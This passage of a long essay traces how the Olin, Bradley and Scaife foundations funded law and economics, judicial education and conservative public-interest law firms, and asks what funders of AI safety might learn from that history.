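# How conservative foundations built a legal movement, and whether AI safety can learn from it

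## The foundations, the law schools and the courts they wanted to change

The conservative legal movement is a loose alliance of scholars, lawyers, judges, organisations and donors who worked from the 1970s to move American law to the right. Much of its early money came from a few private foundations, chiefly the John M. Olin Foundation in New York, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee and the Scaife family's foundations in Pittsburgh. For decades, these foundations funded professors, courses, a society of conservative law students and a string of nonprofit law firms. The federal courts then moved a long way in the direction the foundations wanted. Between 2022 and 2024, the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion, all but ended race-conscious college admissions and stopped requiring judges to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Donors,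 historians and critics disagree about how much of this the money caused.

### How federal judges gain office and make policy

The president nominates every federal judge, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. Confirmed judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. District courts try cases, and courts of appeals review them. The Supreme Court sits above both, and its nine justices choose nearly all the cases they hear. Judges make policy by deciding what statutes and the Constitution mean, because each ruling binds the courts below. Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes the Supreme Court's reading of it, but a reading of the Constitution stands until the Court overrules it or the country amends the text.

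Because judges have life tenure, elections take a long time to affect the law. Judges can rule only on the disputes people bring them, and they mostly choose among arguments lawyers have already worked out. This makes law schools important. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (Teles 2008), the standard history, describes them as one of the institutions that supply courts with "ideas, personnel, and cases". Professors write the articles that make an argument respectable, and their students become law clerks, government lawyers, litigators and eventually judges. Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that elections shape the courts through appointments, but he criticizes earlier political science for rarely looking beyond that.

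### The liberal legal network around 1970

Teles uses the name "liberal legal network" for the law schools, bar bodies, foundations and litigators that sustained liberal legal gains even as the voters who had supported them drifted away. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) summarises his account of its origins. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal agencies needed many lawyers in the 1930s, and many of the liberals who took those jobs later moved into private firms, law faculties and civil rights organisations. In 1963 the Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer for criminal defendants who cannot afford one. Legal aid grew as a result and tended to attract left-leaning lawyers.

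The law schools changed at the same time, doing much of their hiring just as young candidates were moving left. The number of full-time law professors rose by nearly 250 per cent between 1962 and 1977, according to R. Shep Melnick's review of Teles in the Claremont Review of Books. Someone who joined a faculty at thirty in 1970 could easily still be teaching in 2000.

The schools also took up law clinics, in which students represent real clients for course credit. The Ford Foundation began paying for these in 1959. In 1968 only 12 law schools gave credit for clinical work; by 1972, 125 of 147 did, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Law School Clinics Institutionalize Political Activism*. The Roundtable, a conservative-leaning association of donors, credits Ford's millions with overcoming opposition from professors who thought clinics expensive and distracting. Muehlhauser, following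 Teles, also credits the students of the 1960s, who were demanding a legal education relevant to social justice. Ford's money probably sped up something that students already wanted. The clinics gave legal aid offices and liberal litigators free labour and a steady source of recruits.

Ford went further after McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, became its president in 1966. It gave seed money to at least 20 public-interest law firms, which are nonprofits that sue to change the law rather than to earn fees. Philanthropy Daily names the Mexican American Legal Defense Fund among them. Ford's board worried that such a firm might one day sue the Ford Motor Company. In response, Bundy set up a committee that included four former presidents of the American Bar Association and Henry Ford II's personal lawyer to vet the grants, and the board approved them all. The bar association's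 leaders had attacked public funding of lawyers for the poor as creeping socialism in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s they were defending it against Republicans.

Few people in this network probably thought of themselves as party workers. Teles argues that they did not need to, because their institutions shared the Democrats' aims, trained sympathetic recruits and developed policies no matter who held the White House. Conservatives had little to counter this network. In 1971 Lewis Powell, another former president of the bar association, wrote a memorandum for the US Chamber of Commerce that accused businessmen of responding to legal liberalism with appeasement or ineptitude. Around the same time, Californian business interests alarmed by environmental lawsuits helped start the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm (Heilbrunn 2010, *Journal of Legal Education*).

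### Olin, Bradley and Scaife

John M. Olin (1892–1982) expanded his family's gunpowder mill into a large maker of ammunition and chemicals. He created his foundation in 1953 and for some years gave to ordinary causes such as Cornell University, where he had studied. *A Gift of Freedom*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the foundation also passed secret CIA money to groups spreading pro-American ideas abroad. In the early 1970s, campus unrest at Cornell and elsewhere led Olin to take up the defence of free enterprise. In 1977 he chose William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, as the foundation's president.

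The Olin Foundation was never large. John J. Miller, in National Review (2005), writes that its assets never passed $118 million, while Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* puts the maximum at $150 million. On either figure, Ford, with $11 billion in 2004, was more than seventy times its size. Olin made up some of the difference by spending its capital. In the late 1980s and early 1990s it gave away about $20 million a year, roughly three times what a foundation of that size would spend if it meant to last for ever, and a long rise in share prices replenished its assets. Its founder distrusted permanent foundations because he had watched other donors' foundations drift leftward after their deaths. According to Sommerfeld (2001), in *'National Review': Sunset for Olin Fund*, he wrote no formal closing clause but told his trustees that the foundation should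 not exist for ever. In May 2003 it gave Harvard Law School $10 million, the largest foundation grant in the school's history (Harvard Law School, 2003), and in 2005 it closed, as he had wanted.

Bradley's money came from the Allen-Bradley Company, a Milwaukee maker of electronic components. Rockwell International bought the company for $1.65 billion in 1985, and the sale lifted the foundation's assets above $290 million, according to the Bradley Foundation's *Our History*. The older corporate foundation had put about 2.5 per cent of its grants into public affairs. By 1990 the share was 60 per cent. Bruce Murphy, in *Urban Milwaukee*, connects the change with the new president, Michael Joyce. Bradley still makes grants and has given more than $1 billion in total.

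Richard Mellon Scaife (1932–2014) was an heir to the Mellon family's banking, Gulf Oil and Alcoa aluminium fortune. He inherited a reported $500 million when his mother died in 1965 (*Richard Mellon Scaife, conservative billionaire, dies at 82*, Bangor Daily News, 2014). For the *Washington Post*, Kaiser and Chinoy (1999) compiled a record of nearly all his giving and counted at least $340 million to conservative causes since 1962, before adjusting for inflation. By comparison, the Ford Foundation gave away $491 million in 1998 alone. Law was not Scaife's main interest. Over fifteen years he gave at least $1.5 million to the Federalist Society, the group for conservative law students and lawyers, while the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, received more than $23 million from him. But he supplied at least half of the Pacific Legal Foundation's budget in its early years.

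Each foundation had a long-serving manager. Joyce, who came from a family of blue-collar Democrats in Cleveland, joined Olin in 1979 and moved in 1985 to Bradley, which he ran until 2001. James Piereson, a former academic whom Joyce had hired, took over at Olin in 1985 and remained until it closed. Richard Larry, a former Marine sergeant who had studied economics under Ludwig von Mises, joined Scaife in 1969. In 1973 he gathered its grantees in California so that they could meet one another. He was still running the Sarah Scaife Foundation thirty years after he joined, when he said in a profile for his old college, reprinted by the Center for Vision & Values, "We have grant relationships going back 40 years."

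Their allies included the Smith Richardson Foundation, whose money came from Vicks cold remedies, and the Earhart Foundation of Michigan, which had paid for Larry's graduate study. Schmidt and Hartmann (2018) recall in *Lessons in Conservative Philanthropy* that the field was so small that most of its leaders knew and trusted each other. They did not agree on everything, though. Joyce, a Catholic with doubts about pure free-market thinking, was not very enthusiastic about Olin's spending on law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules.

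Admirers wrote most of these accounts. Schmidt and Hartmann worked for Joyce, and Miller's list of Olin grantees includes the Philanthropy Roundtable itself. The dollar figures are fairly reliable, since Kaiser and Chinoy, who had no such ties, report that Olin had $103 million in assets at the start of 1998, which is consistent with the admirers' accounts. Claims about the foundations' influence need evidence from other sources.

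### Field-building, elite strategy and mass pressure

Field-building means paying for the people, posts, courses, meetings and institutions that a field needs, without aiming for one immediate result. The John A. Hartford Foundation did this for geriatrics, the medicine of old age. From the early 1980s it paid for research centres, doctoral students, new curricula and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. Muehlhauser reports that by 2012 it had made 560 such grants, worth $451 million.

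An elite strategy, or inside game, means influencing experts, officials, judges and other insiders. A mass-pressure strategy, or outside game, relies on voters, members, protest and public campaigns. American environmentalists benefited from both in 1970. That year the Internal Revenue Service ruled that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, could keep a tax exemption only if the agency approved each of its lawsuits. Two senior environmental officials in the Nixon administration, William Ruckelshaus and Russell Train, persuaded the agency to back down, and public-interest firms were then generally free to sue. Hardly anyone outside Washington needed to be involved. The first Earth Day, on 22 April, used mass pressure, with some 12,000 local events and, by the usual figure, 20 million participants. Muehlhauser could not find an original source for the 20 million,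 but he says a third of it would still be enormous. Big donors paid for almost none of the Earth Day events.

Field-building can serve either strategy, since a patron can fund student clubs and popular media as easily as professorships. The conservative legal patrons built their field mainly among professors, law students, lawyers and judges, so their field-building was part of an elite strategy.

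### Main events, 1971 to 2025

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1971 | Powell writes his memorandum for the Chamber of Commerce; Nixon nominates him to the Supreme Court two months later |
| 1973 | The Pacific Legal Foundation opens; the Supreme Court recognises a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* |
| 1976 | Henry Manne, a law professor, founds the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course |
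| 1980 | Michael Horowitz, a lawyer, criticises the first conservative law firms in a report for the Scaife Foundation; Ronald Reagan wins the presidency |
| 1982 | Conservative law students hold the conference from which the Federalist Society grows; John Olin dies |
| 1985 | The Allen-Bradley sale enriches the Bradley Foundation; Joyce moves there and Piereson takes over at Olin |
| 1987 | The Senate rejects Robert Bork, Reagan's conservative nominee to the Supreme Court |
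| 1989–91 | Two stronger conservative law firms open: the Center for Individual Rights, then the Institute for Justice |
| 2005–06 | Olin closes; George W. Bush withdraws his nominee Harriet Miers after conservatives object; the Senate confirms John Roberts and Samuel Alito |
| 2008 | Teles publishes his history |
| 2017–20 | The Senate confirms three Supreme Court nominees of Donald Trump, which leaves Republican appointees with six of the nine seats |
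| 2020 | The Institute for Justice wins *Espinoza v. Montana*, a 5–4 ruling on tax credits and religious schools |
| 2022 | *Dobbs v. Jackson* overrules *Roe* |
| 2023 | *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* rejects race-conscious admissions |
| 2024 | *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ends the rule that courts defer to agencies on unclear statutes |
| 2025 | Bradley's board includes Paul Clement, who argued *Loper Bright*, according to Ballotpedia's *Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation* |

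Teles's history, the one later accounts rely on most, came out in 2008, fourteen years before *Dobbs*. The movement's results still looked mixed then, and Melnick ended his Claremont Review of Books piece by wondering what the organising had accomplished and predicting that Barack Obama's judges would dilute the Federalist Society's presence on the bench. Teles's evidence is strong on how the organisations grew, but it is too early to cover directly the rulings that made them famous.

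The funders say the law moved because foundations paid for serious scholarship for decades. A second explanation, the closest to Teles's own, is that the movement succeeded through trial and error, above all because donors accepted Horowitz's criticism and changed what they paid for. A third is that the Federalist Society was decisive because it gave isolated conservative lawyers a place to meet, argue and find jobs. Critics reply that the ideas spread because they suited the corporations and wealthy families who could afford to promote them. A final explanation is that all of this mattered less than the voters, presidents and senators who chose the judges.

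The case also interests funders of AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser wrote his study for one of them, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), and chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. These funders want to know whether this history supports their reliance on experts and officials, and whether it refutes the taming claim, the argument that foundation money weakens movements by steering them towards moderate, professional tactics.

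## The funders' account: support serious scholarship for decades

James Piereson of the Olin Foundation explained its strategy in a podcast interview, Givers, Doers, & Thinkers' *James Piereson & the impact of conservative philanthropy* (2025). He and his colleagues thought "the American people were roughly on our side", but they saw few conservatives in influential positions who could argue their case. Politicians need arguments before they can take an issue to the voters, and in the 1980s those arguments came mostly from professors and from the few newspapers and magazines that educated people read. So the foundation tried to get scholars it liked into the best universities. It expected their work to influence law and policy if it won respect there, though perhaps not for many years.

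The foundation preferred elite universities partly because of the backgrounds of the people who ran it. All its trustees were Ivy League graduates, and Piereson had taught political science at the University of Pennsylvania. The Ford Foundation's grants to liberal scholars and litigators gave them a model. They also admired Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who attacked socialism in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Religion & Liberty Online's *The battle of ideas* summarises an article in which Piereson called that book the seminal influence on the first generation of conservative donors.

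John J. Miller's *A Gift of Freedom* (2005) tells the story at length. Open Society Foundations, George Soros's liberal grant-making network, describes it as an authorised history. The network also invited Piereson to explain what progressives could learn from Olin. The Washington Examiner's review of the book, *Money at Work*, concluded that a donor with convictions and some experience can affect public policy without a vast fortune. Miller repeats the argument in *Agenda Setting* (2015), a guide for donors written with Zinsmeister, which recommends long and steady investment, great patience and a readiness to take openings when they come.

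The Olin Foundation chose people and mostly left them to choose their subjects. Allan Bloom was a popular but little-known teacher at the University of Chicago when the foundation began paying for his seminars on great books. A few years later his attack on the universities, *The Closing of the American Mind*, became an international bestseller. Piereson says nobody at the foundation expected this, and that they could only pay for a platform and wait.

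Olin put more money into law and economics than into any other subject, so the funders' account depends heavily on it. The funders especially like to quote Bruce Ackerman, a liberal Yale professor, who called the field "the most important thing in legal education since the birth of Harvard Law School".

### What economics does to a legal question

In 1947 a federal judge named Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with nobody aboard to look after it. Hand proposed that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

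Suppose a railway crosses a country road. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a collision that would do $100,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. A gate would cost $1,000 a year and cut the chance of a collision to 0.5 per cent, reducing the expected loss to $500. Because the gate would save $1,500 a year, more than it costs, a railway without one is negligent under Hand's test. A full-time guard would cost $10,000 a year and prevent the remaining collisions, saving only another $500. A court applying the test would not blame the railway for having no guard, even after a collision that a guard would have prevented.

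Ronald Coase, a British economist who later taught at the Chicago law school, argued in a 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*, that the legal rule sometimes determines only who bears the cost. Suppose that the law does not make the railway pay for collisions, and that a single farmer uses the crossing. The gate is worth $1,500 a year to the farmer, so he can offer the railway $1,200 to install it, which leaves both better off. If the law does make the railway pay, it will install the gate to save itself money. The gate goes up under either rule, as long as the two sides can bargain cheaply. If thousands of strangers drive over the crossing, they cannot organise such a deal, and the legal rule can then affect whether the gate goes up. Economists call the cost of making and enforcing a deal a transaction cost.

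Scholars soon applied this kind of reasoning to contracts, property, crime and court procedure. It appealed to businessmen because a regulation that required the guard would fail the test, although a railway that saved money by leaving out the gate would fail it too.

### Chicago before Olin

The field began with an accidental hire. In the late 1940s friends of Aaron Director, a free-market economist and Milton Friedman's brother-in-law, wanted to bring him to the University of Chicago, but the economics department would not take him because he had no doctorate. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Henry Manne* (2012), Manne, who came to the law school as a student in 1949, blamed the missing doctorate on writer's block. Henry Simons, an economist on the law faculty, had recently died, and Director's friends got him that post instead. Director took over a required first-year law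 course in price theory, the study of how prices guide buyers and sellers. The requirement came from an older degree scheme.

Director's office was in the library stacks, where he started to read antitrust opinions, the rulings that apply the laws against monopoly. Manne (1993) writes in his history of the field that Director repeatedly found the judges' economics faulty, and that the facts they recited often supported a different result. Edward Levi, who taught antitrust, invited Director to share the course. Other colleagues began to use the new analysis in corporate law, bankruptcy and tax. Most of the faculty were liberals, and Manne thought Director influenced them more through his technique than his politics.

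Director and Levi then won a big grant, which Manne remembered as coming from the Ford Foundation, for a study of antitrust law. Robert Bork, a research associate on the study, later summed it up in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). In 1979 the Supreme Court adopted his description of the main antitrust statute as a "consumer welfare prescription". This is probably the clearest case of the field's scholarship changing federal law, and it took about 25 years. It supports the funders' advice to be patient, but little of the credit belongs to Olin, which made its first grant in the field long after the research was done.

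By the early 1970s, Coase's article had given the field a method, and Richard Posner's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Law*, had applied it to nearly every area of law. The field also gained a respected scholar outside Chicago when Guido Calabresi of Yale published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970. Manne thought the book was crucial because many professors used "Chicago School" as an insult, and Calabresi's work didn't carry that label. In *How Law and Economics was Marketed in a Hostile World*, Manne (2006) says that the field gained momentum only once economists had invented new tools and scholars such as Posner and Calabresi had used them.

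Olin's money, then, helped to spread ideas that already existed. When Coase won the Nobel Prize in 1991, he wrote to William Simon, Olin's president, that the importance of his work might never have been recognized without later work in the field, much of which Olin had supported. A thank-you letter to a donor is weak evidence, but the claim is modest and plausible.

### Manne's courses

Steven Teles calls Manne "the movement's first organization entrepreneur" in his book, as quoted in Mayeux's *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"* (2014). Manne came from a family of Memphis merchants and went to Chicago as a left-winger who expected to become a labour lawyer. The American Law and Economics Association later honoured him as one of the field's four founders, according to ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (2025).

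Manne's early attempt at organising failed. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and of economists to set up a joint committee on how the two professions might work together. Gindis and Medema (2022) conclude that he mainly wanted it to promote his own version of law and economics. The committee soon became inactive and had almost no direct influence, though they think Manne learned from it.

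In 1971 he tried teaching instead. His Economics Institute for Law Professors, first held in Rochester, New York, gave 25 law professors three and a half weeks of microeconomics, the part of economics that deals with individual people, firms and markets. The course was later cut to two weeks. Distinguished economists taught it, and in the early years they left the professors, who each had a copy of Posner's textbook, to connect the material to the law themselves. Participants called it "Pareto in the Pines", after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist for whom a standard test of efficiency is named. Nearly every year the course had more applicants than places, and by 1993 almost 600 professors had completed it.

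Manne claimed that, largely because of this course, every major law school in the country had a basic course in law and economics. He was judging his own work, but outside historians also give him a good deal of credit. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines, and the Origins of the Law and Economics Movement* (Gindis and Medema 2026) finds that the program shaped how the field spread, both intellectually and geographically, but would have failed if law schools had not already wanted social science in the curriculum.

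Manne's connection with Olin came out of another failed project. He had spent years planning a new law school at the University of Rochester, which could not raise the money. In 1973 Frank O'Connell, who then ran the Olin Foundation, heard about the plan and took it to John Olin, who asked, "What the hell is a lawyer doing teaching economics?" Olin changed his mind after reading the papers O'Connell left with him, and in 1974 the foundation gave $100,000 to help Manne open a Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami.

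The center gave law-school fellowships to students who already had advanced degrees in economics. This helped connect two subjects that had stayed apart because law faculties were reluctant to hire non-lawyers and few lawyers knew much economics. The center also ran conferences for scholars who had been working alone at scattered universities. By 1980 its newsletter reached more than 1,200 academics.

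Manne took the center to Emory University in Atlanta in 1980, and then to George Mason University in Virginia in 1986, when he became dean of its law school. There he could build something like the school he had planned for Rochester. He hired new professors with a background in law and economics, and two of the professors he had inherited earned economics doctorates at the school's expense. All first-year students took a long course in statistics, accounting, finance and economics for lawyers. The school offered no separate course in law and economics because nearly every course used it. Manne conceded that this produced "a certain narrowness of intellectual focus", but he thought the benefits outweighed it.

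### How the judges' course worked

Manne was still at Miami when he started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. In two weeks it taught judges basically the same material the professors had studied. They learned price theory, economic ideas of cost, and the theory of the firm, which asks why companies do some things themselves and buy others on the market. The lecturers held differing views, and included both Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, the most famous Keynesian economist in America. The judges also studied some accounting, statistics and finance, which they liked so much that the center turned them into an advanced course. By 1993 it offered five advanced courses, and most of the judges had come back for at least one.

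Any federal judge could apply. *Ideas Have Consequences*, a quantitative study of the program, reports that judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, that the course regularly had more applicants than places, and that the center admitted judges in the order they applied. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and William Rehnquist both attended. By the early 1990s, almost half of all working federal judges had taken the course. Economists have since used the attendance records to estimate how it changed their rulings.

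Business and conservative foundations paid for all this. The course was controversial from its early years, as *Ideas Have Consequences* also notes, because some of its funders had an interest in what the judges decided. Manne answered that the judges knew their own education had left gaps. By his account, most new judges in the 1990s considered the course almost a requirement. The whole center, including its courses for professors, cost about $900,000 a year to run then.

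### Olin goes to the elite schools

Farrell (2018), in *Law and Economics*, a collection of posts that includes an online seminar on Teles's book, describes two ways law and economics gained a permanent place. Manne built his own libertarian law school, while Olin and other rich donors paid for programs at other schools, including liberal ones such as Berkeley.

Olin cared most about the top schools because it wanted places where "faculties, alumni, and students tend to influence the climate of opinion", in words that Miller and Zinsmeister quote. It also counted on law schools competing for students, professors and rank. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* explains that Olin assumed other schools would feel they had to teach the field once it was established at the best ones. Olin paid for work at Chicago, Miami and UCLA, and then at Harvard, Yale,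 Stanford, Columbia, Virginia, Michigan, Georgetown and Cornell.

Harvard was the biggest prize. In the 1980s its law faculty was fighting over critical legal studies, a left-wing school of thought that saw law as a tool of the ruling class. Miller and Zinsmeister say that the quarrel stopped the school from making other tenured appointments for several years, and that students hissed in class. Duncan Kennedy, a professor in the movement, urged graduates who joined corporate law firms to defy their bosses regularly, which worried alumni and employers. Olin offered several years of funding for a program in law and economics, and Derek Bok, Harvard's president, accepted eagerly. The program gave the law school a new intellectual project and helped it answer the charge that Marxists were running it.

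Harvard's center eventually received more than $18 million from Olin, over half of it in a final $10 million grant in 2003. By 2005, 23 members of the law faculty worked mainly in law and economics, and more than four dozen alumni of the program had joined other law faculties.

These numbers are impressive, but they do not show what would have happened without Olin, which is hard to judge. In an internal memo in 2000, Olin celebrated that 61 of its former student fellows at Yale were law professors. Teles suspects that Olin had simply attached its name to some promising people who would have succeeded anyway. According to one former fellow, Yale based student aid only on need, so the fellowships largely replaced money that students would have received from the school. Olin's support for Yale's faculty program, workshops and students' summer research probably made more difference.

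The total that Olin spent on law and economics is a little uncertain. Miller and Zinsmeister put it at more than $68 million, which the Philanthropy Roundtable dates to 1977–2002. That is about $2.6 million a year, and roughly a sixth of the nearly $400 million that Piereson thinks the foundation gave away in all. If the dates are right, the sum leaves out both the first grant to Manne and Harvard's last $10 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right* (2001) reported $40 million over fifteen years for programs at Harvard, Stanford, Yale and similar schools. That figure probably leaves out some other kinds of grant, since if the remaining $28 million had all been spent in the foundation's early years, it would have used up most of the budget for those years.

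Olin could afford this because Piereson raised its spending sharply. When he took over in the mid-1980s, the foundation had more than $100 million but gave away only $3 or $4 million a year. By the end of the decade, it was giving away about $15 million a year. He did not announce the change because he preferred to pick the recipients himself, and an announcement would have brought a flood of proposals. John Olin had left another $100 million or so to his widow, and that money came to the foundation when she died in 1993.

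The grants paid for student fellowships, conferences, books, junior professors and endowed chairs, and helped to create the American Law and Economics Association. The John M. Olin Fellowship for aspiring law professors, which Cady (2016) discusses, was a separate program. Teles found that Olin had very little control over how elite schools spent its grants. A university such as Harvard would hardly have accepted more control, and neither would the scholars whose reputations Olin needed.

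Some grants failed. Miller and Zinsmeister say that a center at Duke "flopped", without explaining why, and count it among a few misfires. UCLA reportedly gave up its Olin fellowships after about a year, when a faculty committee objected that the foundation was using students' financial need to teach them an ideology. Piereson says that conservative donors put too much into business schools, which tended to go along with the rest of the university.

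### How much the money added

Olin turned law and economics from a specialty of one or two law schools into something every good school had to offer. Miller and Zinsmeister call the field "largely the work of one insightful donor", which is too strong, since their own account begins at Chicago in the 1950s.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, offers a different explanation in Farrell's seminar. He argues that law schools had come to care more about research and publication, and that law and economics, by a kind of historical accident, had a ready-made method that suited them. Gindis and Medema's finding about the demand for social science supports this, as does the fate of the rival law and society movement, which applied sociology to law. The Russell Sage Foundation paid for law and society centers at several universities in the 1960s, yet Gindis and Medema say the movement never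 gained a real foothold in law schools. Manne thought sociology lacked models that could predict the effects of a change in the law. So money alone does not seem to have been enough, and the foundations probably sped up the spread of a method that law schools had other reasons to want.

Doing the scholarship first may also have mattered. Muehlhauser's case studies include two fields that courted the public before they had done much scientific work, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Both antagonized scientists in neighboring fields, which plausibly stunted their growth. Law and economics had respected work at Chicago and Yale before it had a rich patron, so critics found it harder to dismiss as something businessmen had bought.

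The funders' evidence is weaker when they trace particular rulings to their grants. Their main example is *Takings* (1985), by Richard Epstein of the University of Chicago, which argued that government should compensate owners when new regulations badly reduce the value of their property. Miller and Zinsmeister say this logic formed the basis of *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court sided with a landowner whom a new law had barred from building on his beachfront lots. But the Court ruled only on regulations that destroy all of the land's economic value, while Epstein also wanted compensation for partial losses. In *What Consequences Do Ideas Have?*, a review of Teles's book, Tushnet (2008) considers law and economics the least important of the movement's three parts, behind the conservative law firms and the Federalist Society. Tushnet was not a neutral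 judge, since he was a leading figure in critical legal studies, a rival of law and economics.

### The field moves away from its patrons

Success changed law and economics in ways Olin had not wanted. Teles found that as the field joined the mainstream it came to resemble academic economics, with more moderate liberals than free-marketeers and so much mathematics that many law professors could not follow it. In Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008), Robert Litan of the Kauffman Foundation, which supports research on entrepreneurship, called the field "incredibly mathematical, very niche, highly theoretical" and said it had lost momentum and, with Olin's closure, its funding.

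Manne disliked law and economics becoming more mathematical. In *The Future of Law and Economics Part 5* (2008), he wrote that the early scholars tried to explain why one legal rule was better than another, and wanted to improve the law rather than show off their methods. He accepted that careful statistics had a place, but was less sure that the best statisticians were the right people to apply them to legal questions.

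The funders had less reason to be surprised by the politics. Calabresi, whose book made the field respectable outside Chicago, was a liberal whom Bill Clinton later appointed to the federal bench. Applying Hand's formula requires estimates of how big a loss is and how likely an accident is, and a liberal economist can supply those as well as a conservative one can. If Olin had insisted on free-market conclusions, professors at Harvard and Yale would have lost the independence that made them worth funding. Manne kept more control at George Mason, but the school lacked Harvard's prestige.

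Miller and Zinsmeister reply that people are wrong to call law and economics conservative. They describe it as utilitarian: it seeks the greatest good for the greatest number and judges what people want by what they do in markets. They say conservatives welcomed it because it favours decentralised choices over government orders and reasoning over sentiment. On this view, Olin got the thing it needed, some balance in law schools where the left still dominated labour, family, civil-rights and constitutional law. According to Teles, Olin's officers thought at the time that economics was more conservative and more scientific than most of what law professors did, so almost any money that moved a school towards it would help.

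This reply lowers the standard somewhat, since a donor who hoped to defend free enterprise might reasonably have expected more than balance. Still, the trustees acted as if they believed it. After Simon died in 2000, they spent the rest of the money on their favourite programs, including law and economics, even though they'd had years to see where the field was going.

Piereson is much less satisfied with the universities as a whole. He says the foundation lost its fight against the growth of programs on race and gender, and that conservatives are now more or less shut out of the universities. He doubts a donor could easily start a center like Bloom's today, or that ideas matter as much as they did when everyone he wanted to reach read the same few newspapers.

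## The learning account: failed law firms, a critical report and a second try

Steven Teles agrees with the funders that money and patience mattered, but he doubts that they knew what they were doing from the start. In his history, as Heilbrunn summarises it, conservatives had no master plan and moved fitfully, gaining ground in some places and losing it in others. Their strength was noticing failures and changing what they funded. The best evidence is the nonprofit law firms, which conservatives built twice, with very different results.

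### Pacific Legal and its imitators

In 1973 a group of lawyers left Governor Ronald Reagan's administration in California to start the Pacific Legal Foundation. Reagan had been trying to cut the welfare rolls, and liberal law firms kept suing to stop him. Edwin Meese, a senior Reagan aide, later told the magazine Insight that some of those firms had federal money, while nobody had the resources to represent the taxpayer. Decker writes in *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* that the start-up money came from J. Simon Fluor, a construction magnate known for building oil refineries. Ronald Zumbrun, the foundation's first president, then took the idea to conservative foundations and to businessmen active in the Chamber of Commerce.

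By 1978 an umbrella organisation had set up six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington, according to *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005). Ann Southworth, a law professor, interviewed 72 lawyers who worked for conservative and libertarian groups. Several of them thought the early firms had copied the outward form of liberal firms without understanding why those had succeeded.

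The early firms mostly filed amicus briefs, arguments an outsider submits in someone else's case. A group that only files briefs doesn't choose the client, gather the evidence or decide which questions to raise on appeal. One founder told Southworth that he wanted to change the psychology of regulators, who had been giving in to liberal groups for fear of a lawsuit. If conservatives threatened to sue too, regulators would fear a lawsuit whichever way they ruled. Such threats might have made regulators hesitate, but they were unlikely to produce new legal rules that conservatives could use later.

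The regional structure caused other problems. A firm that served the businesses of one region took on whatever troubled them, so it rarely became expert in anything, whereas the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had a centre that worked only on car safety. Most of the early firms were also far from Washington, where liberal lawyers had informal lunches with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and reporters knew whom to ring. Liberal groups had allies on the congressional committees that wrote the regulatory statutes, and they monitored the agencies for those committees. Conservatives had few such allies. One of Southworth's interviewees thought the conservative firms should have argued about the Constitution, where Congress's help mattered less, instead of the details of the Clean Air Act.

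Business money made all this worse. To count as charities, these firms had to represent people or causes that could not be expected to pay for their own lawyers. This was hard to believe of groups that depended on corporate donations, and a liberal attorney joked that Pacific Legal was a public-interest firm in the way that ketchup was a vegetable. Muehlhauser, following Teles, adds that businessmen usually dropped their free-market principles when those principles threatened their profits. For instance, a taxi company that holds one of a city's few licences gains from the rule that keeps its rivals off the road, so a law firm that needs the company's donations has good reason not to challenge that rule.

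The Denver firm, the Mountain States Legal Foundation, seems to have had a conflict of this sort. 5280's *This Niche Lakewood Law Firm Has Been Pushing Trump's Agenda for Decades* recounts that the beer magnate Joseph Coors provided its seed money in 1977, and that oil and steel companies also gave. Chip Mellor, a young libertarian lawyer, rose to lead the firm, but the board forced him out over a free-speech issue, according to the ABA Journal. It is not certain that a donor's interest was behind this, but it fits the pattern Teles describes. Mellor later started a firm that kept its distance from business.

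Pacific Legal was more successful than the others. Within a year of its founding, Decker writes, it had gone beyond defending the government and begun suing it on behalf of property owners. Its main target was the California Coastal Commission, which protects the shoreline and tries to widen public access to beaches. The campaign reached the Supreme Court in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The Nollan family wanted to replace a small beachfront house with a larger one, and the commission would allow it only if they let the public walk across their strip of beach. The Court ruled 5–4 that the condition had too little to do with any harm the new house would cause, so the state would have to pay if it wanted the access.

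The early firms also trained people for government. James Watt, who had run Mountain States, became Reagan's first interior secretary, and other veterans took senior legal and policy posts, where they argued against more traditional Republicans for stronger property rights. The common view that the first firms achieved little is therefore somewhat unfair. It is much truer of their briefs than of Pacific Legal, which changed course years before anyone advised the donors to make it do so.

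### The Horowitz Report

In the late 1970s the Scaife Foundation paid Michael Horowitz, a lawyer and former liberal Democrat, to study the conservative firms. His 1980 report called most of their staff "appallingly mediocre". He predicted that the firms would have no substantial effect on American law as long as they served businesses that could afford their own lawyers.

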